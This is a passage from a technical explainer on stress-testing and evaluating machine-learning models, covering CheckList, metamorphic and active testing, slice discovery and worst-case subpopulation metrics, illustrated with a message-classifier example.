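Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software testing and called it CheckList. The tester draws up a table whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

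- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known right answers. "I didn't love the food" is negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in a complaint to an airline, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test changes something that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its score more positive.

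Only the first type of test requires known correct answers, so the tester can run the other two on unlabelled logs. Templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" turn one idea into hundreds of test sentences.

The table shows failure rates, in percent, for models that classify the sentiment of a text. The first three models are commercial services as they were in late 2019.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
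|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "The company is Australian" (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

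Comparing two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, shows what the method adds, though both are long out of date. Their accuracies on an ordinary test set were similar, at 92.7% and 94.8%, but on the sentences that end in "but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

The last row is harder to interpret. BERT and RoBERTa give only a probability that a text is positive, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted any probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. The high failure rates may come more from that choice of range than from how the models handle neutral sentences.

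A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList to find new bugs in it, although they had already tested it extensively. In another study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

A failure rate of 100% on a template doesn't measure how much harm the fault does. If one input in 500 fits the template, the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Passing a test is also limited evidence, because a model can handle "I didn't love the food" and still fail when an unrelated remark separates the negation from the praise.

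### Pairs that differ in one feature

An invariance test can't reveal that a classifier ignores something important. Suppose the message classifier marks every message that mentions a medicine as urgent. It will pass every test that changes the customer's name or adds a typing error elsewhere in the message. To find the fault, the tester needs a small change that alters the right answer, such as changing "My insulin hasn't arrived" to "My insulin has arrived".

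*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives this idea a formal definition. Let d(x, x′) be a measure of how different two inputs are. A contrast set around x is any sample of inputs x′, with their right answers, for which

d(x, x′) < ε

for some small distance ε. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. On the insulin pair, the keyword classifier has an accuracy of 50%, which might look like a half-working model, but a consistency of zero.

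Consistency depends on the size of the set. A classifier that has a 90% chance of being right on each message, independently of the others, is consistent on 81% of pairs but only 66% of sets of four. Testers should therefore compare models on the same sets.

### Altered copies when the right answer is unknown

A metamorphic test checks whether a model's outputs for two related inputs have the expected relation. CheckList's invariance and directional tests use this idea. In the simplest case, the tester rewrites an input x as x′ without changing its meaning and reports a violation if f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. A language model can write the reworded inputs, so the tests take little work to create.

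In a large experiment with this method, researchers used 36 such relations to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports an average failure rate of 18% over 561,267 test runs. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the same work, reports rates of up to 80% for individual relations.

Many of these failures were false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 violations, of which 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the alteration to the input. For example, a misspelling can turn one word into another, and then a different output may be correct. Open-ended answers also cause false alarms, because the tool has to determine whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The share of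 false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The researchers checked equal numbers of violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with a thousand violations counted no more than one with fifty. This means 62% is not the share of real faults among all violations, and multiplying it by 18% to get 11% does not give the share of tests the models really failed. If the relations with the most violations also had the highest rates of false alarms, both shares are lower than these figures.

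A metamorphic test also misses any error that appears in both outputs. In the same experiment, ordinary tests with labels found more faults overall, but metamorphic tests, which needed no human labelling, found some that the labelled tests had missed.

More recent work targets the alterations at likely weaknesses. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), an attribution method scores how much each word contributed to the model's output. A language model then removes the most influential word or replaces it with a weaker one, and checks its own rewrite for meaning and grammar. This alteration should expose models that rely on a single word, but it is also the most likely to change the right answer. In "My insulin hasn't arrived", the most influential word is probably "insulin", and a classifier that changes its output when that word is removed may be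 working correctly. A person should read a sample of the altered inputs before anyone reports the failure rate.

### Templates with new names and numbers

A public test can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filling each with new names and numbers to make 50 variants. They tested 25 language models, found consistently lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

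Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models and found much weaker evidence. One problem is that 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent examples, since 50 of them share each question. The baseline consists of only 100 answers. Taken alone, a score of 80 out of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%, and more variants don't narrow it. Comparing each variant with its own original removes some of this uncertainty, because some questions are hard in any version. The new analysis does so with the model

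log-odds of a right answer = α + β · variant + δ · γ + u

where "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is a separate term for each question's difficulty. If β is clearly below zero, the model does worse on the variants.

The term γ covers another problem, which is that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. A two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the numbers gave a gap of 0.12, with a p-value below 0.001. For each question, γ adds up the sizes of its numbers on a logarithmic scale:

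γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question with the numbers 5, 20 and 300 has γ = 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will do worse on the variants even if the originals were not in its training data.

Only eight of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the variants when the analysis left out the term for large numbers. Four of those differences were no longer significant when the term was included. The other causes seem to vary. The difference for phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

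This weakens the original claim but doesn't prove the opposite, because 100 questions are too few to show that the other 12 models did equally well on the variants. The re-tested models all come from the original study's list and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so neither study shows how the leading models of 2025 and 2026 handle such changes.

Templates don't permanently solve the problem of leaks, because published variants can enter training data as easily as the originals did. CheckList has the same problem because its tests are also public. The message company should keep its templates private and fill them with new names and numbers for each test, drawn from the same range as the originals.

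### Several alterations at once

Inputs in use often have more than one defect. A photograph taken from a moving car at dusk, for example, is both blurred and dark. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a tool that estimates, without running every test, how a model handles such combinations.

The tester chooses some alterations, such as zoom, brightness and motion blur, and gives each six levels of severity, from 0 (none) to 5. Three alterations have 6³ = 216 combinations:

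- 1 with no alteration
- 15 with one alteration
- 75 with two alterations
- 125 with all three

The robustness score of a combination is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right. TestifAI measures the score for the first 91 combinations and trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the scores of the other 125.

If the alterations acted independently, the tester could estimate the score for a combination by multiplying the scores for the single alterations. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.504 for all three together. This works only if the model is nearly perfect on unaltered inputs, and the object detector in these experiments was right on only 82.2% of them. If two alterations had no effect, the detector would score 82.2% on each, but multiplying would give 67.6% for both together. Dividing that product by the unaltered accuracy corrects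 the estimate.

Real alterations often interact. In the robot tests described earlier, models that worked under each disturbance alone usually failed under several at once. TestifAI's random forest can learn such interactions from pairs of alterations, but it can miss effects that appear only with three or more. Arif and colleagues suggest measuring a few of the larger combinations if the tester suspects such effects.

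In tests on four image tasks and one text task, the tool had a reported aggregate error of less than 7% and needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. Its predictions were less accurate where they matter most, with the error reaching 10.9 percentage points for the 27 combinations in which all three alterations had a severity of at least 3.

TestifAI also calculates an aggregate score, the plain average over all the combinations in a set. This average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 216 combinations are divided into eight equal regions, according to whether each alteration is mild (0 to 2) or strong (3 to 5). A model that scores 90% in seven regions and 20% in the region where all three alterations are strong averages 81%, the same as a model that scores 81% everywhere. For this reason, the tool lets users ask about part of the space, such as "blur above 2 and brightness at 5".

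Like the ImageNet-C average, it does not reflect how often each condition occurs in use. All three alterations are present in 125 of the 216 combinations, or 58%, and only one combination leaves the input unaltered.

Strong combinations can also make the object in the picture unrecognisable, so that no answer is right. TestifAI can leave out combinations whose images differ too much from the originals, as measured by a score called Kernel Inception Distance. But Arif and colleagues show pairs of altered images with the same score in which only one is recognisable, so someone still has to look at the images.

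### Equal accuracy, different weaknesses

A model with a high reference score may still do poorly on stress tests, which use inputs specially designed to probe it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs. The training data don't determine which of these models the procedure produces, so the result can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

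To demonstrate this, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on the same data, changing only those random numbers. Average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the fifty models. On heavily pixelated copies, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely helped to predict its accuracy on altered ones. BiT, a larger classifier trained on more data, showed the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

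The effect also appeared in models meant for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions with almost identical calibration on the familiar cameras differed clearly on the new one.

A hundred versions of BERT all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a standard test of judging how similar two sentences are. A tester can measure whether each version rates "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeat this for other professions, and compare the results with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

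These experiments compare retrained models, but they also matter to a tester whose model is fixed, because a stress test result applies only to the trained version that was tested. If the message company retrains its classifier, it has to run the selected tests again, even if the training data and the reference accuracy are the same. It can also train several versions and use stress tests to choose between those that are equally accurate on ordinary data.

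### Examples that a model has failed

A tester can look for a model's weaknesses by running it on a large collection of examples and keeping those it gets wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) used this method to build ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs. Its makers downloaded pictures from public websites and removed any that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), people then removed pictures that showed several objects, leaving ImageNet-A with 7,500 pictures in 200 classes.

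Other models also did badly on these pictures, so the set reveals shared weaknesses, but it isn't a fair way to compare ResNet-50 with other models. Suppose classifiers A and B are both right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On the examples that A failed, A scores 0% and B still scores 90%, although neither is better. In practice errors overlap, so B's score falls too, but A is still at a disadvantage.

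Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this disadvantage with 18 language models on four tasks. They used each model in turn as a filter. The model turned every text into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers learned the task from these lists, each using a random part of the training data. They then removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few easy ones remained.

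On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. When the filter used the same base model as the model being tested, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose.

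Filtering also favoured examples with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and the majority label counted as correct. The stronger the filter model, the less they had agreed on the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't determine whether such examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A failure on one of them may mean only that the model's answer matched the label chosen by two of the five people instead of the other three.

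Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern when people wrote examples to defeat a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two rounds of the ANLI dataset that people wrote to defeat it. They recommend testing a range of models and not measuring the examples' difficulty with the model used to select them.

### Weighting selected examples to get a rate

If the tester selects examples at random within known groups, a simple correction recovers the overall error rate. Suppose the message classifier flags 10% of inputs as uncertain and is wrong on 40% of those. On the other 90% it is wrong 2% of the time. Its true error rate is

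0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2% = 5.8%

The company labels 100 inputs from each group and finds, say, 40 errors in the first and two in the second. The raw error rate is 42 out of 200, or 21%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the population gives the correct rate of 5.8%, less than a third of the raw figure. The earlier check, which labelled only the most target-like messages, had the same bias but lacked the second group needed to correct it.

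The weighted estimate is also more precise than a random sample of the same size. For groups with population shares W, error rates p and sample sizes n, the standard error is

√( Σ W² · p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.10² × 0.24/100 + 0.90² × 0.0196/100 ) = 1.35 percentage points

The standard error for 200 random inputs is √(0.058 × 0.942 / 200), or 1.65 percentage points. A random sample would need about 300 labeled inputs to be as precise as the weighted estimate.

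Neyman allocation, a classic result in survey statistics, improves on an equal split by giving each group a number of labels proportional to W · √(p(1 − p)). Here that means labeling 56 uncertain inputs and 144 others, which lowers the standard error to 1.24 points. Concentrating on the failures can increase the standard error. With 190 uncertain inputs and only ten others, it would be 4.0 points, because those ten would represent 90% of the population.

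The correction requires every kind of input to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. CheckList tests are written by hand, so their inputs have no known chance of selection, and no weighting can turn their failure rate into an error rate. ImageNet-A excludes every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so those pictures had no chance of selection. A tester who searches for failures should therefore record the inputs that the search discarded. The same applies to automatic searches for weak groups of inputs, because those groups are also selected for the model's poor performance on them.

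### Active testing

The chance of selection can also differ for every single input. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose inputs one at a time, with a higher probability for those on which they expect the model to be wrong, and then correct for these probabilities. Suppose there are N unlabelled inputs and the tester can afford M labels. Let q be the probability with which the procedure chose the input at step m, and let L be 1 if the model is wrong on it and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate is

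(1/M) Σ v · L, where v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1]

If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight v is 1, as in an ordinary sample. With 1,000 inputs and 100 labels, the first input picked gets a weight of 0.55 if it was twice as likely as average to be picked, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The estimate is correct on average as long as none of the probabilities is zero.

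Ideally, the tester selects each input with a probability proportional to its expected loss, which here is the chance that the model gets it wrong. The tester doesn't know this chance, so a second model, called a surrogate, estimates it by predicting the right answer. The tester is more likely to select an input if the surrogate assigns a low probability to the tested model's answer.

The tested model's own confidence is a poor guide for selecting examples. When the model is confidently wrong about an input, that input has a tiny chance of being selected, so the estimate usually misses the error and occasionally includes it with a huge weight. In one experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on 250 pictures of clothing, selecting by the model's own uncertainty did worse than selecting at random. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, did best as a surrogate because it made different mistakes.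 To limit the effect of bad predictions, Kossen and colleagues give every input a minimum probability of selection.

Active testing with an ensemble of networks as the surrogate needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to language models, which take a lot of compute to run. It reports that the surrogate can be smaller than the tested model, can learn the task from a few examples in its prompt, and doesn't need updating as labels arrive. It also reports that testers can choose inputs well without first running the tested model on them. The paper offers a way to estimate the method's error from a single run, so that a tester can tell whether the selection is helping.

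*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a surrogate answer each question several times and groups the questions by how much the meaning of the answers varies. It then divides the labels between the groups by an approximate Neyman rule. This saved an average of 22.9% of the expert labels at the same precision. The saving is smaller than in the example with flagged messages, where the best split needs only 200 labels to match about 357 random ones. This is probably because real surrogates don't separate easy inputs from hard ones as cleanly.

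The company can use the same labels to test a second classifier. The weights also keep the estimate for the second classifier correct on average, but it may be less precise because the examples were chosen to target the first classifier's errors.

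## Finding the kinds of input on which a model fails

Tests that people write by hand mostly reveal weaknesses that somebody already suspected. To find others, the message company can search its labelled messages for groups in which errors are unusually common, since each record contains a message, the classifier's output and the right answer. A slice is a group whose members share a property that a person can describe, such as "long messages" or "photographs taken at night".

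### Slices along known properties

The simplest search is to calculate the error rate for each value of every property in the records, such as length, language, topic and time of day. The company should note the number of inputs in each group beside its error rate, since a small group adds little to the overall rate.

The property can also come from comparing two datasets. In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) divided synthetic test data by how much more common each kind of input was in the test data than in the training data. They found that models were strongly biased towards the regions where training data were dense.

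Checking one property of the input at a time can miss a weakness. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age or race alone.

Combining five properties of four values each gives 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 possible slices, because each property can have one of its four values or be left open. Many will contain only a few examples. If the classifier is right on 16 of 20 messages in a slice, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that small samples and rare events made its estimates for groups of patients imprecise. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that real test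 data can severely overstate or understate a model's performance on a subgroup.

The study of patient groups also points out that the best achievable score differs between groups. A slice with many errors may be hard for any model, for example because its messages lack the facts that determine urgency. The slice still matters to the customers in it, but a better classifier might not help them.

### Regression of errors on properties

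Properties often occur together, and a regression can separate them. Suppose 20% of the reference messages are in German, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of these but on only 7.5% of the others. That looks like a problem with German. However, 60% of the German messages are long, compared with 10% of the others, and in every language the classifier is wrong on 30% of long messages and 5% of short ones. The company can fit the model

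log-odds of an error = α + β₁ · long + β₂ · German

where "long" and "German" are 1 if the message has that property and 0 if not. With enough data, β₁ comes out at about 2.1, so length multiplies the odds of an error by about eight (e^2.1), and β₂ comes out at zero. More training data in German would help only to the extent that it contained more long messages.

This equation assumes that length has the same effect on the odds in every language. If the classifier fails only on long German messages, the company needs a third term for the combination of length and language. Or it can fit a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the messages on whichever property best separates errors from right answers, so the company doesn't have to specify combinations in advance. Neither method shows that a property causes the errors. To test that, the company can compare the classifier's outputs on pairs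 of messages that differ only in that property.

### Slices that nobody has recorded

Some important properties are missing from the records. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, and the models had learned to rely on the drain, so they often made errors on patients without one, some of whom may not have been treated yet. A hospital can't slice its X-rays by whether they show a drain if nobody has recorded which ones do.

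Automatic slice discovery tries to find such groups from the images and errors alone. Domino does this in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each image into an embedding, in a space where images lie close to phrases that describe them.
2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
3. **Describe.** For each cluster, the program takes the average embedding, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder.

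The second step differs from ordinary clustering. If zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its right answer and f(xᵢ) the model's output, Domino looks for clusters j that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(f(xᵢ) | j)^γ

When γ is 0, the clusters depend only on the embeddings. A higher γ favours clusters whose members share a type of error, such as a bird detector's false alarms on pictures of empty sky.

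To find out how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weaknesses from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a slice on which the model did badly. Some slices were rare, some broke a correlation the model might rely on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

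Domino missed almost two thirds of the weaknesses. On photograph slices that broke a correlation, its clustering did worse than a simple baseline that groups images by correct answer and model output. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no weak slices.

### What people conclude from a slice

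A cluster of images is of little use until someone can say what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and collected 60 groups of its errors for five kinds of object, such as giraffes and skis. Domino produced 20 of the groups, a similar tool called PlaneSpot produced 20, and the other 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

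Fifteen computer science students each saw 20 images from each of 12 groups and, for each group, described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each group. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. They found the required minimum of 15 matching images for 136 descriptions.

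| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Significantly more images fitted the description with either tool than with random errors, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. Even the percentages of correct descriptions may be too high. The matching images came from the same collection that the tools had searched, so some of the errors that suggested a description could also have helped to confirm it.

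Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from the two tools, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for those tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools look for errors. If a model misses skis in 30% of photographs, whether or not there is snow, a tool could still collect 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed them. The description "skis in snow" would fit all 20 but would describe the weakness incorrectly.

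All three students gave the same description for only 25% of the tools' slices, and each gave a different one for 30%, so a company that uses such a tool should collect several descriptions of each slice and test them all.

### Weaknesses of language models

A benchmark for language models can contain thousands of questions on many subjects, and a model's total score does not show the large differences in its accuracy across them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, solved 75.1% of problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships.

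The EvalTree method has a language model write down the skill that each question requires. It embeds these notes and clusters them, then keeps splitting the clusters until each contains a single question. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the root, narrower skills on the branches and single questions at the ends. A language model also describes each branch.

The tester chooses an accuracy threshold τ. Starting at the root, EvalTree uses a binomial test to check whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below τ. It reports a branch only if every sufficiently large sub-branch is also significantly below τ, and otherwise continues down the tree. If a model does badly on abstract algebra but well on basic arithmetic operations, this rule keeps EvalTree from reporting "algebra" as the weakness.

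Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods on MATH and on a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They looked for weaknesses in one part of each dataset and measured performance on another part, where it was lowest on the weaknesses found with EvalTree. They also trained a model on new problems that targeted its weaknesses. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of problems written for mathematical reasoning in general.

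A model can also score low on a slice because the labels are wrong. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and EvalTree found a branch on sensitive communication in which GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests in this branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so the low ranking revealed a problem with using votes to measure quality. The message company should therefore reread some of the "errors" in a weak slice to check the labels before it retrains its classifier.

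### False findings from searching

A search through many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose the classifier is wrong on exactly 10% of every kind of message, and the company tests 200 slices at the 5% level. It should expect about

200 × 0.05 = 10

significant findings, all of them false. They can also look serious. If each slice contains 100 messages, the worst of the 200 will typically show about 19% errors, almost twice the true rate.

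Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests, and leave any adjustment to the choice of τ. For a fixed list of 200 slices, the company could use the Bonferroni correction, with a p-value limit of 0.025%, or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Neither works well for clusters an algorithm has built around the errors, because the number of groups it could have formed is unclear.

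Fresh data avoid this problem, however many groups the search went through:

1. Divide the labelled messages at random into two parts, and search only the first.
2. Write down each suspected weakness as a description that another person could apply, such as "mentions a delivery date that has passed".
3. Have someone who can't see the classifier's errors pick out the messages in the second part that fit.
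4. Test whether the error rate on these messages is higher than 10%, and correct for the number of descriptions.

If the search produced ten descriptions, each needs a p-value below 0.5%. At that threshold, the company needs about 45 labelled messages that fit a description to have a better than 80% chance of confirming a slice whose true error rate is 30%. If only one message in 100 fits, a random sample would need about 4,500 labels to include 45 of them. The company can instead search its unlabelled log for messages that fit and label a random sample of those.

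The second part of the data also gives a fairer estimate of how bad the slice is, because the search will have favoured slices that looked worse than they are. Step 3 tests the description instead of the original cluster. People may have described the cluster wrongly even if the model also makes many errors on new messages that the same algorithm assigns to it. If the company plans to pass all messages about missed delivery dates to staff, it needs to know the error rate on those messages.

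### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A model can also have a weakness that nobody has managed to describe. Li and colleagues measure how badly a model could do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The tester chooses the properties z that can define a subpopulation. Let μ(z) be the expected loss on inputs with properties z, which for a classifier can be the error rate. The worst-case loss is then

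W(α) = the average of μ(z) over the share α of inputs with the highest μ(z)

The same quantity is the solution of a simpler problem:

W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + average of max(μ(z) − η, 0) / α }

The best η is the expected loss at the edge of the worst group. Investors call this formula "conditional value at risk" and use it to measure their average loss in their worst cases.

If message length is the only property, the reference data give these results:

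| Share α | The worst group | Error rate W(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All long messages | 30% |
| One third | 60% long, 40% short | 20% |
| 50% | 40% long, 60% short | 15% |
| 100% | All messages | 10% |

For the worst 50%, the calculation is (0.20 × 30% + 0.30 × 5%) / 0.50 = 15%. With η at 5%, the second formula also gives 5% + (0.20 × 25%) / 0.50 = 15%.

The table also applies to future shifts. Under covariate shift, a new mix of inputs counts as a subpopulation of share α if no importance weight exceeds 1/α. When the company changed its contact form, long messages had a weight of 3, so the new mix corresponds to a share of one third. The table already included its error rate of 20% before the form changed.

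A tester who can't decide on a share can instead find the smallest α at which W(α) is still acceptable. If the company accepts 15% errors, this α is 50%. A smaller α is better, because it means the model does well enough even on small groups.

The method needs expected losses, not the losses on individual inputs. If the company collected the 10% of its messages with the highest losses, it would get the 10% that the classifier got wrong, with an error rate of 100%. The result would be the same for any classifier with 90% accuracy. The tester therefore first has to estimate the expected loss μ(z) by regressing the losses on the properties, using any machine-learning method.

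Li and colleagues divide the data into several parts. They fit the regression on all parts but one, use it to predict which examples in the remaining part belong to the worst group, and correct the predicted losses with the actual ones. The result is essentially the average actual loss in the predicted worst group. They repeat this for each part and average the results. If the regression separates hard inputs from easy ones poorly, the predicted group won't match the true worst group, and the estimate of W(α) will tend to be too low.

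On data from 4,788 warfarin patients, a simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, including on the worst 5%. That supports using the simplest model, but every model's loss on this group was up to six times its average.

A second experiment tested whether the method can choose between models before a shift happens. Four models classified land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, they had similar accuracy, and one called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. On the worst subpopulations of the same images, a model based on CLIP had the lowest loss. Li and colleagues then looked at images from 2016 to 2018:

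| Model | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The model that ranked first on worst-case loss later did best, while the model that ranked first on average loss had the lowest overall accuracy. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models, and earlier work had already given reasons to expect CLIP to be more robust.

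### Keeping part of the population fixed

The worst subpopulation may differ from the full population in ways that the tester doesn't expect to happen. In the example with two languages, the worst 20% of messages are all long, and 60% of them are in German, whereas 20% of all messages are. If the company expects its customers to write longer messages but not to switch language, these messages are the wrong group to examine.

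Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester choose which variables must keep their distribution and which may change. Their method then finds the share of inputs with the most errors within each value of the fixed variables. Suppose the company fixes language. The worst 20% of German messages are all long and have 30% errors. Only 10% of the other messages are long, so the worst 20% of these are half long and half short, with 17.5% errors. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 17.5% = 20%, compared with 30% when language is not fixed.

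Their main experiment used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the records of emergency patients. Doctors at one hospital ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients, and doctors at a second hospital did so for 23%. The researchers kept patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of tests vary. In data from the first hospital only, 23% of patients in the worst 39% subsample had the test. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to its estimated accuracy on that subsample, and well within the estimate's 95% interval.

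The analysis also showed that the model is likely to do worse at hospitals where doctors test widely instead of selectively, because having the test was a weaker predictor of sepsis in smaller worst-case groups. However, only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate there. The share of sepsis cases the model misses would be a more useful measure.

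Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that estimating the worst-case loss for very small subsamples takes a lot of data, and that the estimate can be too low. Li and colleagues also dispute the proof behind the method's confidence intervals, although the two groups' formulas are very similar.

### Worst cases that may never happen

A worst case can be too unrealistic to matter. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a model that uses a doctor's order for a test as a sign of disease. If test ordering can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Fixing the size of the subpopulation doesn't always help, because in a simple example from the paper, the worst 20% has the same pattern.

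Their answer is to describe the possible shifts with a few parameters and limit how far these can move. For the laboratory test, the new probability of an order is

P(test | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + δ)

where σ turns log-odds into a probability and η is the log-odds in the reference data. The parameter δ can have one value for sick patients and another for healthy ones. The tester then looks for the values within the limits that give the highest loss. Data from other places can suggest reasonable limits. For example, going from an 11% to a 23% chance of a test, as between the two hospitals, takes a δ of about 0.9.

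The tester can calculate the loss for any δ by reweighting the reference data, but large shifts produce large weights and unreliable estimates. It can also be hard to find the worst combination of parameters. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ, which is easier to maximise within the limits. If δ changes the log-odds that a message is long, the company's error rate in percent is approximately

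10 + 4δ + 1.2δ²

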